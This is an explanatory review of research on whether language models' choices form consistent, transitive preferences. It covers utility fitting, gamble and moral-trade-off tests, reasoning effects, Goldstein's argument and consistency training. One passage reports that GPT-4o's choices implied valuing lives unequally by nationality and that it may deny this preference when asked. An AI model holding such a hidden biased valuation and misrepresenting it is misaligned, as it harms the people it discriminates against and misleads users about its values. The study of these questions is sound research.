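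The researchers also trained linear probes, which are simple formulas applied to a network's internal activity, to predict an outcome's utility from the activity it produces when presented alone. As models got larger, the probes came to predict choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This suggests that large models represent something like a score for each outcome, although it does not show that they use the score to choose.

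### What these measures can show

The fitted utilities predicted choices that the researchers had left out of the fitting, and this is the evidence that the models' choices form an ordering. The lack of cycles in the utilities' ranking is not evidence, because any set of scores would rank the outcomes without a cycle, whatever the models had answered.

A cycle rate below 1% is far lower than the 25% that random picks would produce. But many of the 500 outcomes, such as a kayak, a fall in poverty and an asteroid impact, differ so much in value that no sensible chooser would form a cycle from them. The rate also depends on confidence, because the researchers counted cycles in sampled preferences. Suppose two models both fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, but one chooses A over B and B over C 70% of the time, and the other 95%. If a researcher draws one answer for each pair, the first model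 produces a cycle 15% of the time and the second 0.5%, although both have a perfectly transitive order. The rise in confidence may therefore explain part of the fall in cycles.

Confidence is also a poor measure of completeness. A chooser who considers many options equally good has complete preferences but will not choose confidently between them. A chooser who cannot compare two options must still pick one when the choice is forced, and may do so confidently out of habit.

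When unsure between two outcomes, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, because averaging the two orders gives a 50% choice probability and makes the utilities fit much better. But averaging would improve the fit whatever caused the habit, because utilities assigned to outcomes cannot represent a tendency to pick a particular letter.

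A better test, based on the small-improvement argument, would be to take a pair for which the model answers "A" whichever outcome is listed first, such as a horse and a cloud storage account, and add $10 to one of them. If the model was indifferent, it should now choose the improved outcome in both positions. If it still always answers "A", it may be unable to compare the two, or $10 may be too little to matter.

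Even a clear ordering may depend on the role a model is playing. When the researchers told a model that it was a particular politician, its utilities changed. The simulated Bernie Sanders's utilities had a correlation of 0.98 with the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's, but only 0.13 with the simulated Donald Trump's. Even without such instructions, a model can have an ordering that few people would endorse. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny this preference when asked directly.

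### Gambles and portfolios

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, applied the statistical tests that psychologists use on people. They gave ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 every pair of gambles within five sets of five. Three of the sets were based on Tversky's. Each pair appeared in six wordings and both orders, with ten random seeds, for 60,000 choices in total.

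For each model, set and wording, the researchers tested weak stochastic transitivity and whether the choices fitted a mixture of transitive orders. Each test gives a Bayes factor, which measures how much more probable the recorded choices are under the restriction than without it. They counted a value below 0.316 as substantial evidence of a violation. Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors were that low, ten for the mixture and one for weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from models fine-tuned to chat or follow instructions, and seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six of the 11 came from one wording, which gave prizes with a dollar sign and chances as percentages.

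A model that ignored the gambles could also pass these tests. If it always answered "Gamble 1", it would choose every gamble 50% of the time once the researchers combined the two orders, and an equal mixture of all rankings predicts the same rate. Random answers would give nearly the same rates. They would favour the mixture over a single ranking, because small chance deviations from 50% often form majority cycles but rarely exceed the limits of the triangle test. The base models, which were trained only to continue text, showed this pattern, with the mixture consistently fitting best. They may therefore have passed the tests because they ignored the gambles.

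Buchanan and Foster found transitivity at or near its maximum when twelve models chose between investment portfolios. A typical question offered a choice between an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10% and an expected return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The models also rejected portfolios with both a lower return and a higher standard deviation, so their choices depended on the numbers. But changing a portfolio's position could change how much a model valued it, and adding a third, clearly worse portfolio could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two. The models' rankings were mostly stable, and these shifts changed their choices only when two portfolios were close in value.

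Buchanan and Foster also report a "completeness index", but it measures the probability that a model's answer is one of the permitted letters. A model that answered "A" or "B" at random would score perfectly, even if it could not compare the portfolios.

### Moral trade-offs

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) studied options that are harder to rank than portfolios with two numbers each. They asked five models which of two acts was morally worse, for example a boy setting traps to kill stray cats or a professor giving a student a bad grade out of dislike. Each act violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for others' physical well-being, which gave 21 pairs of principles. The researchers used six groups of acts, each in both orders, for 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total. They read the probabilities of the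 answers "1" and "2" directly from the models, so the choice rates contained no sampling error.

| Test | What the choices must do | Sets that passed |
|---|---|---|
| One order, half the time | follow the same ranking at least 50% of the time for every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One order, 90% of the time | follow the same ranking at least 90% of the time for every pair | 8 of 60 |
| Mixture of orders | fit some mixture of transitive rankings | 13 of 60 |

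The difference between the first two tests matters to anyone who relies on single answers. A model that follows a ranking 55% of the time on every pair passes the first test, but 45% of its sampled answers contradict the ranking. DeepSeek V3.2 passed the first test on nine of its 12 sets and the second on none. GPT-5.2 passed the first on ten sets and the second on six, and it accounted for six of the eight passes at the 90% level.

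Even the first test is strict, because a single cycle among the 35 possible triples in a set of seven is enough to fail. If a model picked the winner of each pair at random, only 0.24% of sets would pass, so 36 passes out of 60 is strong evidence of some order. If 1% of triples were cyclic, independently of each other, about 30% of sets would contain at least one cycle. In practice the share would be lower, because cycles cluster when one reversed pair creates several. Even so, the failures here conflict less with the low cycle rate in *Utility Engineering* than they seem to.

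A set can pass the first test and fail the mixture test, as with the adviser who chose A over B and B over C 90% of the time but A over C only 70%. The researchers also had no sampling error to allow for, so they counted even a small excess over the limit as a failure. Studies of people usually count only violations too large to be due to chance.

The order of presentation had a large effect. In 26 of 30 comparisons, swapping the two acts in every pair gave a different ranking or changed which violations occurred. In one of Grok's sets, the violation of physical care went from the worst of the seven to the second least bad. Position bias can also create an ordering where there was none. If a researcher presents the principles in each pair in the order they appear on a list, a model that always answers "1" will reproduce the list as a perfect ranking.

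When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models satisfied both the 50% test and the mixture test. All four ranked violations of physical care as worst and violations of loyalty as least bad. However, none of Gemini 2.5 Flash's separate sets fitted a mixture, and for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, each model's average ranking differed from all its separate rankings. An average of mixtures is itself a mixture, so averaging can make the data fit a mixture when the separate sets don't, but it can't undo the fit when they all do. Averaging can also create or remove a single order, as pooling people's choices can.

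Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over the two positions. This is a reasonable way to find out how a model's choices depend on the outcomes themselves, because it removes a bias towards one letter. But users usually ask a question once, in one order, so testing each order separately is a better guide to how consistent the answers will be.

Wasson and colleagues queried the models between January and April 2026 with reasoning switched off, because they could not extract the probabilities after a model had reasoned. They also left out Claude because it does not provide token probabilities. Their results may not hold for later models or for models that reason before they answer.

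### Reasoning before answering

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility. The axioms are completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C.

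Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested several families of language models on all four axioms and measured the share of each model's decisions that complied. Models that reasoned in writing before answering scored consistently higher than those that did not. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that models chose almost completely rationally with written reasoning, but that without it their choices were noisy and sometimes ignored probabilities.

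Arithmetic may explain much of this. In an example from Tak and colleagues, a model chooses between $5 for certain and a 10% chance of $100. It calculates that the gamble is worth $10 on average and takes it. The reasoning model they studied most closely, Qwen3-4B, switched from the sure amount to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payoff exceeded the sure amount. A model that calculates one number for each option and picks the larger behaves as a score model, so it cannot choose in a cycle. It also chooses less like a person. Qwen3-4B, for example, showed little of the extra sensitivity to losses that people usually have, and it took the stated probabilities almost at face value.

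No such formula exists for judging which of two summaries is more coherent. On this task, *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found that reasoning made models less consistent. The paper measured how often the models agreed with human judgements, and the share of groups of five summaries whose comparisons contained no cycle, which would be about 12% for random picks. The table gives results for four of the ten models.

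| Model | No cycle, direct answer | No cycle, with reasoning | Agreement with people, direct answer | Agreement with people, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 86.6% | 55.8% | 58.3% | 66.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 65.0% | 67.8% | 67.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.8% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 73.5% |
| DeepSeek V2 | 93.1% | 79.4% | 72.7% | 74.9% |

All ten models' choices between summaries became less transitive when the models reasoned first. Liu and colleagues suggest that the written reasoning applied different standards to different comparisons. A model might prefer one summary because its sentences are in a better order and another because it repeats itself less. The researchers also used older models that they prompted to reason, whereas developers now train many models to do so. This may partly explain why the results differ from those of Tak and colleagues. It is still unknown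 whether reasoning would make the moral choices more consistent.

### Goldstein's argument

The philosopher Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that language models must have intransitive preferences because of the way they produce text. The argument runs as follows:

1. A language model gives every possible next word a probability. It then outputs the most probable word or draws one at random.
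2. In an ideally rational model, these probabilities respect what the sentences mean. Its answers to "A or B?", "B or C?" and "C or A?" must therefore come from one set of probabilities over complete orderings of A, B and C.
3. The model is uncertain, so it spreads its probability over several orderings.
4. The most probable answers can then form a cycle.

Suppose the model gives a probability of 40% to the ordering A > B > C, and 20% each to B > C > A, C > A > B and C > B > A. Then the probability is 60% that A ranks above B, 60% that B ranks above C, and 60% that C ranks above A. A model that always gives the most probable answer will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and someone could use this as a money pump. This is Condorcet's paradox, with possible orderings in place of voters.

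If one ordering has a probability above 50%, the most probable answer always agrees with it, so the cycle cannot arise even if the model is uncertain. Goldstein accepts that the model must spread its probability over enough orderings, but expects this to be normal because a model trained to predict varied text does best with varied predictions. Training also penalises extreme predictions. This argument is weaker for chatbots, because developers train them further to give the answers that people prefer.

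A model that picks an ordering at random for each answer can occasionally produce a cycle, even if it has only two orderings. So can a person with a fixed ranking who makes random errors. Such cycles are a problem for anyone who relies on the answers, but they are not evidence of cyclic preferences.

The measurements often contradict the premises. The second premise implies that a model's choice probabilities fit a mixture of orderings, which was true of only 13 of Wasson and colleagues' 60 sets. In 36 of the 60, the more probable answers to each question formed a consistent order. In half of GPT-5.2's sets, every choice had a probability of at least 90%, so the model had little of the uncertainty that the third premise requires. These results show that the argument is a poor guide to how often language models choose in cycles. They do not refute Goldstein's claim about ideal rationality,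 because a model that avoids cycles by violating the second premise is not ideally rational in this sense either.

Goldstein also allows that a model could be consistent within one conversation. If the conversation already includes its choices of A over B and B over C, it can choose A over C to match. Mazeika, Song, Wasson and their colleagues all asked their questions separately, so their results do not show how consistent a model would be when the conversation includes its earlier answers.

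### Training for consistency

Developers can also train a model to be more consistent. Liu and colleagues' method, REPAIR, estimates a ranking from human comparisons that may contradict one another, generates new comparisons that agree with the ranking, and fine-tunes a language model on the result. Like the other ways of repairing preferences, it would remove a cycle even if the annotators' preferences were really cyclic.

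Liu and colleagues report that training made the models more consistent without reducing their agreement with people. The trained models also did better in sorting programs, which save time by assuming transitivity. But the measurements give little reason to expect that removing cycles would improve agreement with people. When answering directly, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B both avoided cycles in about 95% of groups of summaries, but Mistral agreed with people on 64% of comparisons and Gemma on 74%. When Llama 2 13B reasoned before answering, it became much less transitive but agreed with people more.

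Position bias seems to matter more for agreement with people. Swapping the order of the two summaries changed Mistral's answer for 40% of pairs and Gemma's for 22%. When Liu and colleagues reworded their instructions in ten ways, the wordings that made a model less sensitive to position generally also made it agree with people more.

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes a training penalty that needs no human judgements. It is based on theorems that choices satisfy certain axioms if and only if some objective, such as a utility function, could explain them. A developer would give a model invented problems, check its answers against the axioms, and penalise it for violations.

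Suppose coffee costs $2 and tea $1, and a model with $10 to spend buys four coffees and two teas. When the prices are swapped, it buys two coffees and four teas. Each time, the other basket would have cost only $8, so the first purchase implies that the model prefers the first basket, and the second implies the opposite. The contradiction disappears if the developer counts a basket as rejected only when it costs less than 80% of the budget, so this measure of consistency is 0.8 and the penalty is 0.2.

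For simple problems, such a penalty may have little to correct. Andrews cites tests in which GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on the same measure, where 1 is perfect, and was more consistent than people in similar experiments. Training it to be even more consistent would not make it imitate those people better. It could bring the model closer to their preferences, but only if their inconsistencies were errors and the model's ordering was already roughly right.

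The penalty cannot make the ordering right. A model that reversed its answer to every pairwise comparison would be just as transitive. Andrews stresses that a fully consistent model may still have terrible goals, and proposes the penalty only as an addition to other training. Consistency can help a model predict people whose own choices are nearly consistent. In one study that Andrews cites, a forecasting network predicted consumers' choices much better after researchers fine-tuned it on artificial choices that satisfied the axiom.

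Developers who want to give a model a different ordering need examples of the choices it should make. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the majority from 73.2% to 90.6% on questions held out of training. A larger language model played the citizens, using profiles from US census data, so the votes may differ from those of a real assembly.
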